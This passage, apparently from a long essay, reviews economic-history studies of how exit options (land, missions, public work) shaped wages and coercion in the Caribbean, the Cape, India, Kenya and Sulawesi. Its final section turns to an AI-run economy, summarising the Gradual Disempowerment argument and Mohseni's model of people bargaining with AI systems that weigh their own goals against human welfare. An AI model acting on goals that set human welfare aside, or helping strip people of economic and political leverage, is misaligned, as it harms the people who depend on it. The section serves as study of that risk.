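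The main estimate depended on a few societies with an unusually large cereal advantage. When Cook and colleagues capped the top 3 per cent of values, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. Adding climate controls had a similar effect on the estimates that allowed for land productivity or reliance on farming. In some versions of the analysis, as the older theory would predict, land productivity was associated with more levels of authority and cereals were not.

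Cook and colleagues also questioned the claim that tuber-growing societies were no more hierarchical than non-farming ones. The original comparison included societies with no recorded main crop among those that did not grow cereals. After excluding these, they found that societies that relied more on farming had more levels of authority, whether they grew cereals or tubers.

These results make the size of the cereal effect uncertain and allow for a larger role for land productivity. They do not show that the effect is zero, since an estimate can lose significance when the data are too limited to measure it precisely. Evidence from the Atlantic crop exchange and from archaeology still supports the theory, so cereals probably helped states form, but the Ethnographic Atlas alone is a weak basis for estimating how much.

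### Why this does not settle what hill people wanted

Even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about why a particular group grew roots. Two hill villages that both live on taro and have never paid tax would look the same in the Ethnographic Atlas, even if they grew it for different reasons. One village's founders might have fled a rice-growing kingdom and chosen taro because soldiers could not easily carry it off, while the other's ancestors had always lived there and grew taro because it did well on wet ground.

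The statistical method also leaves out the choices that interested Scott. To avoid confusing the effects of crops with the effects of rulers, Mayshar and colleagues used data on what the land was suited to, not what people planted. This makes their work more useful for explaining why states developed in some parts of the world and not in others. To learn whether people in the Burmese hills planted root crops to avoid tax, a historian would need to find families who could have grown rice but gave it up when tax collectors became able to reach them.

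## Statistical studies and a trial: wages and coercion when workers gained a way out

Colonial officials in the Caribbean and southern Africa kept yearly records, including figures on wages, prisoners and farm workers, that historians lack for the old kingdoms of Southeast Asia. Economists have used these records to study whether people who kept working for others did better when it became easier to leave. An experiment in India addressed a similar question about paid public work.

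### Leaving the sugar plantations

Former slaves in Britain's Caribbean colonies became free to leave the plantations on 1 August 1838. In many colonies, at least half had left by early autumn. Many returned by the following spring because they could not find other work, but wages had jumped. Dippel and colleagues, whose study covers 14 sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913, found that wages stayed high until 1845 and had fallen back to their old level by 1848.

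They attributed the fall to what they called legal coercion. Planters controlled the colonial legislatures, and many local magistrates had once been plantation overseers. Freed people had expected to keep their cottages and the plots where they had grown food under slavery, but planters treated both as security for a year's work. The sugar harvest required about 90 hours a week and came at the same time as the food harvest, so workers had to neglect their own crops. If a man left in mid-season or refused the hours, the planter could evict him and destroy his crops, so he could not rely on his plot as a way out of plantation work.

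Buying land was difficult too. The Crown owned 83 per cent of Trinidad and kept it off the market until Indian labourers began to arrive in large numbers. Some governments sold land only in large lots, and former slaves could not legally pool their money to buy a plantation. Those who did get land could lose it through taxes. A smallholder with five acres could pay more tax than a planter with 500, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2016). After 1869 the Jamaican government took back 18,000 acres of smallholdings for unpaid taxes.

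Many people occupied empty land. Jamaica had 10,000 squatters by 1844 and perhaps 40,000 by the mid-1860s. Magistrates often treated trespass as theft, so someone could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned estate. In 1865 the trial of a villager who had grazed animals on such an estate led to the Morant Bay Rebellion, in which 600 people died. Colonial governments also restricted emigration, and those of Trinidad, Guyana and Jamaica helped pay for indentured workers from India.

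These measures were probably not the only reason wages fell. In 1846 Britain began to phase out the tariff that had protected West Indian sugar from foreign competition, which left planters with less money to pay workers at about the time wages dropped. The early wage figures therefore cannot show how much of the fall came from the law.

The law also did not keep people on the plantations for good. Jamaica had 2,114 small freehold farms in 1838, 19,397 in 1845 and 111,957 in 1890. The people who worked them had left one kind of employer but still sold in markets. Small farmers and squatters produced about 10 per cent of Jamaica's exports in 1850 and 39 per cent in 1890. Small farmers elsewhere sold cocoa, arrowroot and livestock. Selling crops gave these farmers the cash for taxes and tools that the poorer families of Lango lacked.

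### Islands with and without spare land

Barbados and St Vincent are neighbours, and both grew almost nothing but sugar under slavery. Barbados is low and flat, and plantations owned more than 95 per cent of it. In St Vincent, sugar grew in a ring around the coast, and 70 per cent of the island was still public land. According to VoxEU, the hills had made little difference to slaves because the island was too small for runaways to hide there. After 1838, freed people in St Vincent could farm in the hills, while a worker in Barbados who quarrelled with a planter usually had no land to fall back on except a garden the planter owned.

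In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes in 1848 and 1852 wrecked many of the sugar mills, and most planters did not rebuild because sugar prices had fallen too low. Two more hurricanes, in 1867 and 1871, destroyed every remaining mill on Tortola, the main island. As planters abandoned their estates, former slaves took up livestock farming on small plots of their own.

Over about 20 years, the ratio of Virgin Islands wages to Barbadian wages rose to 2.7 times its earlier level, even though the collapse of the plantations, the main employers, should have pushed wages down. Imprisonment rose in Barbados and fell in the Virgin Islands. The gap between the shares of their populations jailed each year shifted by 1.5 percentage points, compared with an earlier rate of about 2 per cent.

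This comparison fits the claim that an exit option helps people who still work for wages, but two islands can differ in many ways. So Dippel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in all 14 colonies.

### Cheaper sugar and weaker planters

By 1913 sugar sold for a quarter of its 1838 price. Across the colonies, sugar prices and wages had no clear relationship, although standard trade theory predicts that wages would fall with the price. Dippel and colleagues argued that two effects offset each other. Cheaper sugar made each worker less valuable to a planter, which lowered wages. It also drove planters out of business, and those who remained were less able to keep people from farming for themselves, which raised wages.

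They measured the planters' power by sugar's share of a colony's exports. They then estimated how wages changed with the price of sugar, holding this share constant, and with the share, holding the price constant. They multiplied each estimate by the corresponding change in price or share between 1838 and 1913 to get the results in the table.

| Colonies | Wage effect of cheaper sugar | Wage effect of weaker planters | Total change in wages | Change in imprisonment |
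|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar persisted (such as Barbados and Antigua) | −24% | 0 | −24% | 0 |
| Sugar partly declined (such as Trinidad) | −24% | +24% | 0 | −29% |
| Sugar collapsed (such as Grenada and the Virgin Islands) | −24% | +44% | +20% | −53% |

These figures are predictions for typical colonies, not averages of what workers in each group earned. The working paper also treats changes in log wages as percentages. Converted exactly, the predicted changes are a fall of 21 per cent where sugar persisted and a rise of 22 per cent where it collapsed. The abstract of Dippel and colleagues' 2020 article reports changes in the same directions but gives no percentages.

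The estimates changed considerably between versions of the research. In the table, a complete collapse of sugar raises wages by 44 log points, or about 55 per cent, before the effect of the lower price. In the 2016 version, the complete collapse of the plantation system doubled wages. According to VoxEU's description of the 2017 version, halving the planters' power raised wages by 60 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review's *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets*, a summary of the 2018 version, reports that wages rose 38 per cent more in Grenada than in Barbados over the whole period. The versions measured planters' power in different ways and used different statistical methods, so some variation is natural. In all of them, wages rose where plantations declined, but no single percentage deserves much weight.

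### Whether weaker planters caused the rise in wages

Suppose a new market for cocoa opens. Workers leave the plantations to grow it, the remaining planters raise wages to keep their staff, and sugar's share of exports falls. The figures would show weaker planters and higher wages, even though the planters' weakness had not caused wages to rise.

To deal with this, Dippel and colleagues looked for causes of sugar's decline that had nothing to do with workers' choices. One was how much of each colony was highly suitable for sugar cane, which they hired a specialist to calculate from temperature, rainfall, elevation, slope and soil. As the price fell, planters gave up poorer land first, so sugar declined faster in colonies with less land suited to cane. The other cause was hurricanes, which could end sugar production on an estate for good because cane has to reach a mill within hours of cutting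 and mills were expensive. Dippel and colleagues found almost the same wage effect as before when they used only the part of sugar's decline that these two causes predicted.

They also repeated the analysis with other exports in place of sugar. Wages did not fall significantly as the share of cocoa, coffee, limes, livestock, arrowroot or fruit grew, and for some of these crops wages rose. The sugar result is therefore less likely to be a general effect of export booms.

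The geographical test cannot fully separate the value of the land from the planters' power to keep people off it. Hills that were bad for cane could be good for a family farm, as in St Vincent, and Grenada was ideal for cocoa. As sugar declined and new crops spread, people in such colonies gained better land to farm and faced weaker planters. Either change would raise wages by improving the exit option, so the study still supports the general claim.

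The evidence on coercion is less direct. The records count everyone who went to prison, including ordinary thieves, but omit evictions, unfair taxes and refusals to sell land. A historian of Grenada reported that two-thirds of court cases there between 1850 and 1890 involved legal coercion, and Dippel and colleagues thought this was probably typical. They wrote in the abstract of their working paper that reduced coercion of smallholders could statistically explain most of the rise in wages, and a VoxEU article put the share at about three-quarters. The claim does not appear in the 2020 abstract. In a doctoral thesis on Jamaica, Olivier (2018) found that planters had manipulated public investment to influence wages. Investment rose significantly after 1866, when direct rule from London replaced the planters' assembly.

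Dippel and colleagues also had death rates for parishes in Grenada, Jamaica and Nevis. Within a colony, an extra tenth of a parish's cultivated land under cane went with about six more deaths per thousand people each year. Nobody recorded wages by parish, so this cannot confirm the wage result, but it suggests that sugar's dominance harmed people's health as well as their pay.

The Caribbean evidence partly supports both of the theories of coercion that seemed to conflict. When freed people first gained a good exit option, planters used the state to close it, as Domar would have expected. Later, planters became too weak to keep it closed. They had relied on the British navy to put down revolts, and naval spending in the Caribbean also fell, from £600,000 in 1838 to £200,000 by 1870. Imprisonment then declined and wages rose, which fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that better outside options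 reduce coercion. Caribbean workers did best where the plantations were failing, which fits their other finding that employers use more force when workers produce something valuable.

### Mission stations in the Cape Colony

The Khoe, who herded livestock in what is now South Africa, lost most of their cattle and grazing land to Dutch settlers, war and smallpox. By the late eighteenth century, most Khoe in the settled districts had no independent living and worked on settlers' farms. They were legally free, but from 1787 a Khoe worker needed a pass to move between farms, and getting one required the employer's cooperation. Any settler could claim the labour of a Khoe person found without a pass. The British governors who took over in 1806 tightened the system, and Ordinance 50 abolished it in 1828.

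Workers could leave the farms for Protestant missions, where they could get food, shelter and a piece of land. Some missionaries also helped residents take abusive employers to court. Genadendal, the oldest station, had more than 3,000 residents by the 1830s, most of them Khoe. Settlers complained that the missions attracted workers who would otherwise be on their farms, which is good evidence that some people preferred mission life to farm service. But missions often stood on poor land. The government gave the Moravian Church the site of Genadendal because it was remote and unsuitable for profitable farming.

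Links and colleagues combined the locations and opening dates of 30 missions with 194,003 yearly farm records from a tax census covering 1775 to 1844. They compared changes on farms that gained a mission within 100 kilometres with changes on other farms. For example, if farms near a new mission went from 2 Khoe workers to 4 while other farms went from 2 to 2.6 over the same years, the estimated effect of the mission would be the extra 1.4 workers.

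The results were close to this. A nearby mission was associated with 1.37 more Khoe workers per farm, when the average farm had about 2. The number of slaves per farm did not change measurably. Moravian missions had the largest effect on Khoe employment, followed by those of the London Missionary Society. The effect of other missions was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a count of workers can show

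In Links and colleagues' theory, a mission could raise or lower the number of workers on nearby farms. It gives workers a reason to refuse farm service, which would reduce their numbers, but it also draws Khoe families into the area, and some of them may look for work on those farms. A fall of 1.4 workers would therefore have fit the theory as well as the rise did.

The theory predicts that farmers near missions would treat Khoe workers less harshly. The census cannot test this because it recorded the numbers of workers, slaves, animals and crops, but not wages, hours or punishments. Links and colleagues say that Khoe workers joined the farms "on better terms", which may be true, but they infer this from the number of workers.

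The same increase could have happened on worse terms for workers. A farmer who needs ten people at harvest and three in winter benefits if someone else feeds the other seven through the winter. A mission could have done that, much as villages in colonial Zambia supported miners whom the copper companies had dismissed. Even with this fallback, the mission's residents would have been cheap seasonal labour for the farmer. To tell whether this happened, a historian would need to know what farmers near missions paid and whether workers could refuse a bad offer at harvest.

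Links and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that missions had simply made the surrounding farms more prosperous. They reasoned that more prosperous farmers would have acquired more slaves as well. But slaves mostly grew crops, while Khoe workers mostly looked after animals, and farms near missions also had many more cattle and sheep. Larger herds may have made farmers want more herders, whatever other choices those herders had. The result also disappears when the study counts missions within 150 kilometres instead of 100.

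The end of the pass laws in 1828 ought to provide a stronger test. A refuge is of little use to someone who can be arrested on the way there, so missions should have mattered more after the laws ended. Links and colleagues found that, after that year, a nearby mission was associated with a further 0.84 Khoe workers and 0.47 fewer slaves per farm, although the estimate for Khoe workers is only weakly significant. They concluded that farmers had replaced slaves with Khoe workers who could now move freely.

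The records are poorly suited to this test. The census data for the other districts end by 1828, leaving only Stellenbosch for the next 16 years. The data do not give the location of farms within Stellenbosch, so the study assigns all of them the same distance from a mission. It therefore cannot compare farms near a mission with farms far from one in those years. This matters more because Britain abolished slavery during this period, so farmers would have lost their slaves with or without a mission nearby. The data also seem to contain errors. The study's highest value for slaves as a share of a farm's workforce is 176, although a share cannot be more than 1.

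### Better-run public work in India

Caribbean hurricanes and Cape missions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between places may explain some of the results. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) avoided much of this problem in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, a study of India's rural employment guarantee. The scheme entitled each rural household to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year on public projects, but workers often waited a long time for their wages, and officials stole some of the money.

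The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a payment system that identified workers by their fingerprints, and agreed to choose at random which areas would get it first. The experiment covered 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people, so it was large enough to affect whole local labour markets. If only a few people in each village had received better public work, landowners could have hired other villagers at the old wage.

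In the areas that got the new system first, the earnings of households registered for the scheme rose by 14 per cent and poverty fell by 26 per cent. About 12 of every 14 rupees that a household gained came from outside the scheme, mainly because private employers paid more and hired more. Workers also said they would need a higher wage to accept a job, as bargaining theory predicts.

The increase in private employment needs more explanation, because employers usually hire fewer people when wages rise. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar thought some landowners had been holding wages down by hiring fewer workers than they could profitably use. Suppose a landowner can hire ten workers at 100 rupees a day, but an eleventh will not come for less than 110. If he has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh costs him 210 rupees a day, which is her own wage plus 10 more for each of the others. If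 she produces 150 rupees' worth, he does not hire her. If public work then pays 110, nobody will work for him for less. He has to pay the first ten workers 110 whether or not he hires the eleventh, so she adds only 110 to his costs. He hires her, and both wages and employment rise.

Two other findings support this explanation. Employment increased more in villages where a few people owned most of the land, and landowners' returns fell. Landowners therefore had reason to prefer a badly run scheme, just as Lewis's plantation owners had reason to keep peasant farms unproductive. But bargaining was probably not the only cause. Poor households had more to spend, and local businesses outside farming grew, so some employers may have hired more people because they had more customers.

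Public work, like a subsistence plot, gives people another way to live if they refuse a private job. But officials control public work, so a family that depends on it can hold out against an employer only if those officials open a work site and pay on time. The reform shows how much this matters, because it changed the reliability of a scheme that already existed on paper. The guarantee also covered only 100 days per household, whereas a plot can provide food all year if the harvest is good.

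Public wages also bring in cash from taxpayers elsewhere, which people can spend in local shops, while a family that eats its own maize creates no such demand. The Indian result is still strong evidence that a better alternative can raise private wages, but giving each household a plot of equal value might have had a smaller effect on employment.

### Employers who still needed workers

As wages rose, plantation employment fell in the Caribbean, but private employment rose in India. The difference makes sense if many Caribbean workers left to farm, while most Indian workers needed only a more believable threat of leaving to get higher wages. In both places, those who kept working for private employers earned more because the employers still wanted them.

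Caribbean planters needed a large workforce to cut and mill cane, Indian landowners needed people to plant and harvest, and Cape farmers needed herders. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, Cape farmers could no longer import slaves to replace workers who left. Each group of workers had some leverage before its exit option improved, although the law prevented many workers from using it.

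Employers in Guyana could reduce workers' leverage by bringing in labour from abroad, without removing the exit option. Between 1838 and 1913 Guyana received a net total of 230,000 indentured immigrants, most of them from India. Dippel and colleagues estimated that this immigration lowered wages by about 21 per cent, roughly as much as the collapse in the price of sugar did.

None of the three studies covers employers who no longer needed any workers. The nearest case is the Virgin Islands after the last mills were gone, when families could still live on their animals but had no planters left to bargain with.

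## How exit options were lost

A family can lose its exit option while it still has its land. Caribbean planters used courts and evictions to stop people from leaving, but in many places families lost the option less directly, through a tax payable only in coins, a growing population, a new road, or a neighbour's decision to plant trees.

### Taxes payable only in cash

Kenya's white settlers needed workers, and the colonial government hoped that taxes would push people to work for them. The historian Karin Pallaver describes this policy in a chapter of Hofmeester and de Zwart's *Colonialism, Institutional Change, and Shifts in Global Labour Relations* (2018). In 1901 the government introduced a yearly tax of one rupee on each hut in the coastal districts. At first people could pay with labour, livestock or trade goods, but later the government accepted only cash. It raised the rate to three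 rupees, and in 1910 it added a poll tax of three rupees for men over sixteen who did not owe the hut tax. It introduced the poll tax first in the districts that already supplied the most workers, because it wanted more workers from them.

The table compares the tax with the pay of an unskilled worker, who had to work thirty days to earn a month's wage. A rupee was worth two shillings.

| Period | Tax on one hut or man | Monthly wage | Days of work to pay it |
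|---|---|---|---|
| About 1910 | 3 rupees | 4–5 rupees | 18–23 |
| Just after the First World War | 8 rupees | 5–8 rupees | 30–48 |
| 1923 | 12 shillings | 12–14 shillings | 26–30 |
| 1929 | 12 shillings | 16–18 shillings | 20–23 |

A single man could usually earn his tax in a month or less. A married man owed more, because he paid tax on each wife's hut and often paid for relatives who had no money. In 1927 a labour commission put the average family income in the African reserves at 90 to 110 shillings a year, of which 28 went to direct taxes.

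Even so, most people did not work for the settlers to pay the tax, because they had crops or livestock to sell. One farmer complained to a government inquiry in 1912–13 that a Kikuyu man had only to stroll into Nairobi with six chickens to raise the money. In 1903 a Kikuyu farmer could earn over ten times as much by growing potatoes as by working for wages for the same time, and three times as much after produce prices fell. The Kamba sold cattle, goats and sheep, and continued to when the tax rose in 1920–21. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the colonial secretary told Parliament in 1933 that relatively few Africans in Kenya depended on wages for their tax money. He had a motive to make the tax sound light, since an MP had just asked him to reduce it, but Pallaver's district records support his claim.

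Many of the young men who did take jobs wanted to buy livestock for bridewealth, the payment a groom makes to his bride's family. Employers usually fed them, and some of the men saved 75 to 90 per cent of their pay. Once married, they could live from their own fields and herds, and most used this exit option to stop working for settlers.

The tax then reduced the herds. It was due by the end of March, so many families sold animals at the same time and prices dropped. If the tax is 12 shillings and a goat sells for 6, a family has to sell two goats, but if the price falls to 3, it has to sell four. A fixed cash tax therefore forces families to sell more of their goods when prices fall. In the slumps of 1921–22 and the early 1930s, the tax became a real hardship and more young men left the reserves to look for work.

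About 24 per cent of men aged fifteen to forty worked for wages in 1914, and 34 per cent in 1926. Taxes probably contributed, but so did more obvious coercion. During the war, a man with a regular job could avoid conscription as a military porter. Pallaver reports that economic historians generally think taxation had a limited effect on wage labour. Taxation pushed almost everyone into some kind of market, but only families with neither animals nor good land near a town had to send someone to work for wages.

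### More people on the same land

Population growth in the reserves, especially the Kikuyu ones, also helped recruiters after the war. Some Kikuyu families moved to settlers' farms as squatters, where they could grow food and graze animals in return for 180 days' work a year. Many built up large herds. But their fields belonged to their employer, so they could not rely on them for food if they left him.

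Tanzania had far more room, though Spalding wrote in 1996 as if free land there had already run out. In 1985 the country had 2.3 hectares of arable land per person. The 2022 census counted 61.7 million people, nearly three times as many as in 1985. The same land divided among them would come to about 0.8 hectares each, close to the 0.7 that Kenya had in 1985, when it already seemed crowded. Farmers have cleared more land since 1985, so the true figure is probably higher, but a Tanzanian family can no longer count on finding unoccupied land.

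Families usually lose the chance to move before they lose the ability to feed themselves at home. Suppose a family plants one hectare at a time, farms it for two years and then rests it for six. It needs four hectares. If two sons divide the land, each can still plant one hectare, but his fields now rest for only two years. The harvest may hold up until the soil wears out. By then both sons may have children and no spare land to give them.

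Crowding also changes who counts as a relative. Guinness (2015), in *The Development Squeeze*, describes the Maututu of Papua New Guinea, who had planted so much oil palm that they were running short of garden land. Their kin groups restricted membership so that only people of the lineage kept access. This protected members but presumably made it harder for someone with a weaker claim, such as a distant cousin hoping to come home from town, to get a plot.

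These changes are hard to see in wage figures. Frankema and van Waijenburg (2012), in *Structural Impediments to African Growth?*, compared wages in nine British colonies in Africa. In Kenya, rural pay fell from 89 per cent of urban pay before 1914 to 52 per cent in the 1940s, as one would expect if crowding left rural workers with fewer alternatives. In Uganda, however, the ratio rose from 49 to 76 per cent over the same period. The ratio also depends on urban pay, so it is only weak evidence of what alternatives rural workers had.

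They also found that unskilled workers in West African cities earned more than twice as much as those in East Africa, even though Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, had plenty of land. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, where African farmers had built up the cocoa trade, rural workers earned about as much as urban ones. Having a good crop to sell may therefore help workers bargain for higher wages more than having plenty of uncultivated land. But the wage gap between East and West Africa already existed at the start of the colonial period, so cocoa cannot be the main reason for it.

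### Roads and settlers in the hills

In the hills of mainland Southeast Asia, governments gained the means to reach people who had once been too far away to tax. A lorry on an all-weather road can fetch rice from 300 kilometres away in a day or two, while an ox cart needed forty days. According to Scott, helicopters and information technology had also made distance matter less since 1945.

Governments also had new reasons to go into the hills. Scott wrote that they wanted the natural resources there and secure, productive borderlands. To get these, they moved in valley people who were short of land and whom they expected to be loyal. He called this "engulfment". Chinese farmers had moved into some of these hills with maize centuries earlier, but now governments organised the migration.

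This meant that flight no longer threatened the state. The old kings had too few people, so each family that left was a loss. Governments after 1945 had crowded valleys, and a hill family that moved deeper into the forest left room for settlers. Even hill people who could still get away had little leverage, because the state wanted their land more than it wanted them.

Scott thought governments were doing this everywhere, which is probably too strong. The Karen "hiding villages" in Burma show that some people could still stay out of an army's reach, but they endured great hardship, and hiding was a much worse option than farming where no soldiers came.

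### From the frontier to the capital

Precolonial African rulers had also found it hard to govern at a distance. Spalding quotes a description of their states as webs of relationships that weakened with distance from the capital and eventually faded into areas with no state. A family could therefore leave one ruler's territory without entering another's.

Colonial powers then divided almost the whole continent into territories with fixed borders. Jeffrey Herbst's *The Creation and Maintenance of National Boundaries in Africa* notes that most of these borders have hardly moved since the late nineteenth century, although nearly everyone agrees that they are arbitrary. It argues that keeping them was a rational choice for both colonial and independent governments, given how Africa's population and ethnic groups were distributed. People still crossed the borders, as Tanzania's coffee smugglers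 did. But anyone who crossed to stay now needed another government to tolerate them, and that toleration could end suddenly, as it did when Nigeria expelled Ghanaian migrants in 1983.

In *Migration, the politics of protest, and state consolidation in Africa* (1990), Herbst argued that large numbers of Africans had stopped trying to escape political authority and were moving towards it, into the cities and above all the capitals. He thought much of African politics could be understood only in light of this change in what he called the traditional exit option.

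In Hirschman's terms, these migrants may have given up some exit and gained some voice. A thousand angry families outside a ministry are much harder for a government to ignore than a thousand who disappear into the bush and stop paying taxes. But the migrants have to buy their food, so they cannot hold out for long without wages, trade or help from relatives in the countryside.

Hyden found the same movement when he reassessed rural Tanzania in *Sam Maghimbi, Rural Society and the Economy of Affection*. Since the early 1980s, agricultural development had stalled and migration to towns had accelerated. He treated the condition of rural households as both a cause and a result of the difficulty of developing rural areas.

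This fits poorly with his original argument that peasants resisted capture by staying on their farms. But some of those who left may have had a choice. A young woman who moves to Dar es Salaam because the family plot is too small has lost an exit option, but her brother may have moved because he preferred town life, and could still come home. Not everyone who stayed had become poorer, either. By the 2010s, many farming households had acquired better houses, more consumer goods and more schooling.

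### Cacao on shared land

The Lauje highlanders of the Indonesian island of Sulawesi gave up their exit option largely through their own decisions. The anthropologist Tania Murray Li, who visited them repeatedly between 1990 and 2009, describes how this happened in *Land's End* (2014).

In 1990 the Lauje grew rice and maize in forest clearings. When they moved on, the land went back to the descendants of whoever had first cleared it, and anyone who needed more could clear new forest. But they had also grown tobacco for sale since about 1820, and later shallots and garlic. Drought, wild pigs, monkeys and disease destroyed crops, and many families were permanently in debt to traders on the coast.

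Cacao promised a steady yearly income that might pay for decent clothes and schooling. Li (2014) stresses in *No Food Sovereignty Here* that no company had seized the land and no official had told people to plant cacao. She thought their reasons for planting it were sound.

The Lauje lost shared land when families planted cacao on it. Rice leaves a field free after the harvest, but cacao occupies it for many years. The Lauje thought that people owned what their work had produced, so whoever planted the trees came to own the ground beneath them. Suppose ten families share 40 hectares. A family that plants two hectares of cacao keeps all the income from it, while all ten families bear the loss of shared land. If every family does the same, half the land is no longer shared. Even a family that foresees this has reason to plant quickly, because otherwise its neighbours will take the land.

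Within about fifteen years, many families had lost their land or were living on farms too small to grow their own food. A typical family with a small plot planted all of it with cacao and bought rice. In a bad year it borrowed to pay for food or fertiliser, and if it could not repay, it lost land to a richer neighbour, often a relative. Village headmen on the coast settled disputes, usually in favour of powerful people they knew. Li argued that this changed what it meant to sell a crop, because people who had to sell in order to eat could no longer refuse a low price and had to take whatever price competition set.

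In 2009 disease badly damaged the cacao. Wealthier farmers moved their money into cloves and bought more land from the poor, many of whom were left destitute, without land for a food garden. Li's *Can there be Food Sovereignty Here?* (2015) points out that many farmers elsewhere who look independent get by on government payments, wages or money from relatives in town, but the Lauje had almost no such income.

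Some Lauje men looked for work on the new oil palm plantations. Managers thought the Lauje too independent and preferred migrants from Java, who depended entirely on the plantation and were easier to discipline. The Lauje lost jobs because of their reputation for independence, even though they no longer had an exit option.

Guinness objected that Li's account was bleaker than her evidence required. Most of her research came from the dry middle hills, where generations of farmers had cleared nearly all the forest. People further inland still had forest to cut and had not planted all their land with cacao. This limits how far her findings apply, even among the Lauje. But the pattern extended beyond a few neighbourhoods, since *Cultivating cacao*, a study of farming on Sulawesi, cites other researchers who linked the wider boom to private ownership, unequal wage relations and landlessness.

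### Going back to farming in a crisis

People who keep some land, or have relatives with land, can return to it when other work disappears. In India's official labour force survey, agriculture's share of employment rose from 42.5 per cent in 2018–19 to 45.6 per cent in 2019–20, when the Covid lockdown sent millions of workers home from the cities. Farming had been losing workers for years, so the rise suggests that many families could still return to it.

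Where land is short, relatives support returning workers largely by eating less themselves. Suppose five adults live on a harvest of 200 baskets, or 40 each. If two sons return from the city and their work raises the harvest to only 210, all seven must live on 30 each.

Returning to their villages also gives workers little bargaining power in a slump, when that fallback is most useful to them. A closed factory loses nothing when its workers stay away, just as the Zambian copper companies lost nothing when the miners they had dismissed went home.

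In Kenya after the First World War, by contrast, employers still wanted workers. Tens of thousands of porters went home from the army, and war deaths and influenza had reduced the number of men available. African farmers were also growing more, so fewer of them wanted to leave their fields. Settlers were expanding at the same time, and the result was the worst labour shortage in the colony's history. Farm wages rose one or two rupees a month above their 1914 level, but higher prices meant the money bought less.

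The government responded with a 1919 measure that let officials compel men to work for up to sixty days a year on roads and other government projects, for less than private employers paid. By 1921 monthly wages had fallen back to between 4.5 and 5.5 rupees, though a slump had also begun by then. As Domar would have predicted, the authorities had a reason to undermine workers' exit option because it was a good one and labour was short.

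### What the law could have protected

The Kenyan government imposed the cash tax and could have made it less damaging. It cut the rate from 16 shillings to 12 after Africans protested. It could also have kept accepting livestock, so that families didn't have to sell their goats in the same few weeks.

Governments likewise imposed the settlement schemes in the Southeast Asian hills. A law recognising hill farmers' rights to resting fields as well as planted ones might have protected the farmers, but the governments that would have had to pass and enforce it wanted the land themselves. In Tanzania, the population grew so quickly that no law could have kept land empty, and a law could at most have determined who had a claim to what was left.

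On Sulawesi, legal protection might have made more difference. Guinness describes a village in Sumatra where a resident official defended most farmers' claims to common land until they had learned what oil palm was worth. The village became the most prosperous of its kind in the area. In Papua New Guinea, villagers worked with relatives who had become lawyers and civil servants to protect land or win it back in court. The same approach might not have worked for the Lauje, whose headmen tended to side with the powerful.

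A complete ban on selling land would also have had drawbacks. In *Indigeneity, Capitalism, and the Management of Dispossession*, Li observes that people often don't behave as schemes to protect collective land assume they will. Some ask for individual rights so they can take advantage of a new market. A Lauje farmer who could not sell would have kept a place to grow food, but might have been unable to borrow against it or raise the money to move to town. A smaller restriction would have protected only enough land to feed each household and left the rest open to cacao.

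The case for some protection is strongest for the children. A couple who planted their last hectare with cacao in 1995 knew they were taking a risk, even if they misjudged it. Their daughter had no say in that decision, but in 2009 she was the one looking for somewhere to plant maize.

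## Bargaining models of people and an AI-run economy

If AI took over most work, most people could end up like the Virgin Islands families who still had their livestock but had no planters left to bargain with. Several writers have tried to work out what terms people could then expect.

### When economies and states need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because neither could run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms need workers, and what workers buy with their wages determines much of what firms produce. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and need most people to obey the law without being forced to. People can also vote,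 strike or boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues thought the everyday dependence of firms and states on people might matter more.

If AI did most of the work, a government could tax AI companies instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens. Foreign aid had a similar effect in Tanzania. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can now refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

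Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute loss of economic power. A family suffers a relative loss if its income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, because it is richer but has much less influence over what the economy produces. The loss is absolute if the family struggles to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies have outbid it for land and energy.

But rulers who needed people have not always treated them well. Russian landowners needed peasants so badly that they wanted the state to forbid them to move. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that societies have done terrible things to their members, but thought that dependence on people had limited the harm. Their claim is more convincing about what prevents the worst outcomes than about what produces good ones.

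### The parts of Mohseni's model

Mohseni models the question as a bargain in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The model is theoretical, since nobody has observed an AI-run economy, and its numbers come from formulas Mohseni chose. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems reliably act as if they had goals, and makes no claim about what they feel or want.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
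|---|---|---|
| Human share | $x$ | Fraction of all resources that people get |
| Human productivity | $s$ | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI |
| Capability | $\kappa$ | How much the AI achieves with all the resources and people's full cooperation |
| Independence | $\theta$ | Fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people |
| Imposed cost | $\gamma$ | Fraction of $\kappa$ that people could make the AI lose if bargaining failed |
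| Care | $\alpha$ | Weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| Human loss | $\delta$ | Fraction of their earlier welfare that people would lose if bargaining failed |

Care is what Mohseni calls alignment. Human welfare rises with resources, but each extra unit adds less than the one before:

$$u_H = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their welfare was $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.632. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, people need only a one-fifth share to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 is also 1. The AI would control the other four-fifths, so people would suffer a large relative loss without becoming poorer.

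What the AI achieves for its own goals depends on whether people get a large enough share, $\bar{x}$, to keep doing the work it relies on:

$$G = \begin{cases} \kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x \geq \bar{x} \\ \theta\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

The AI's overall payoff, $(1-\alpha)G + \alpha u_H$, weighs its own goals against human welfare. If bargaining fails, people get a fallback of $(1-\delta)$ times 0.632, which is 0.316 if they would lose half their earlier welfare.

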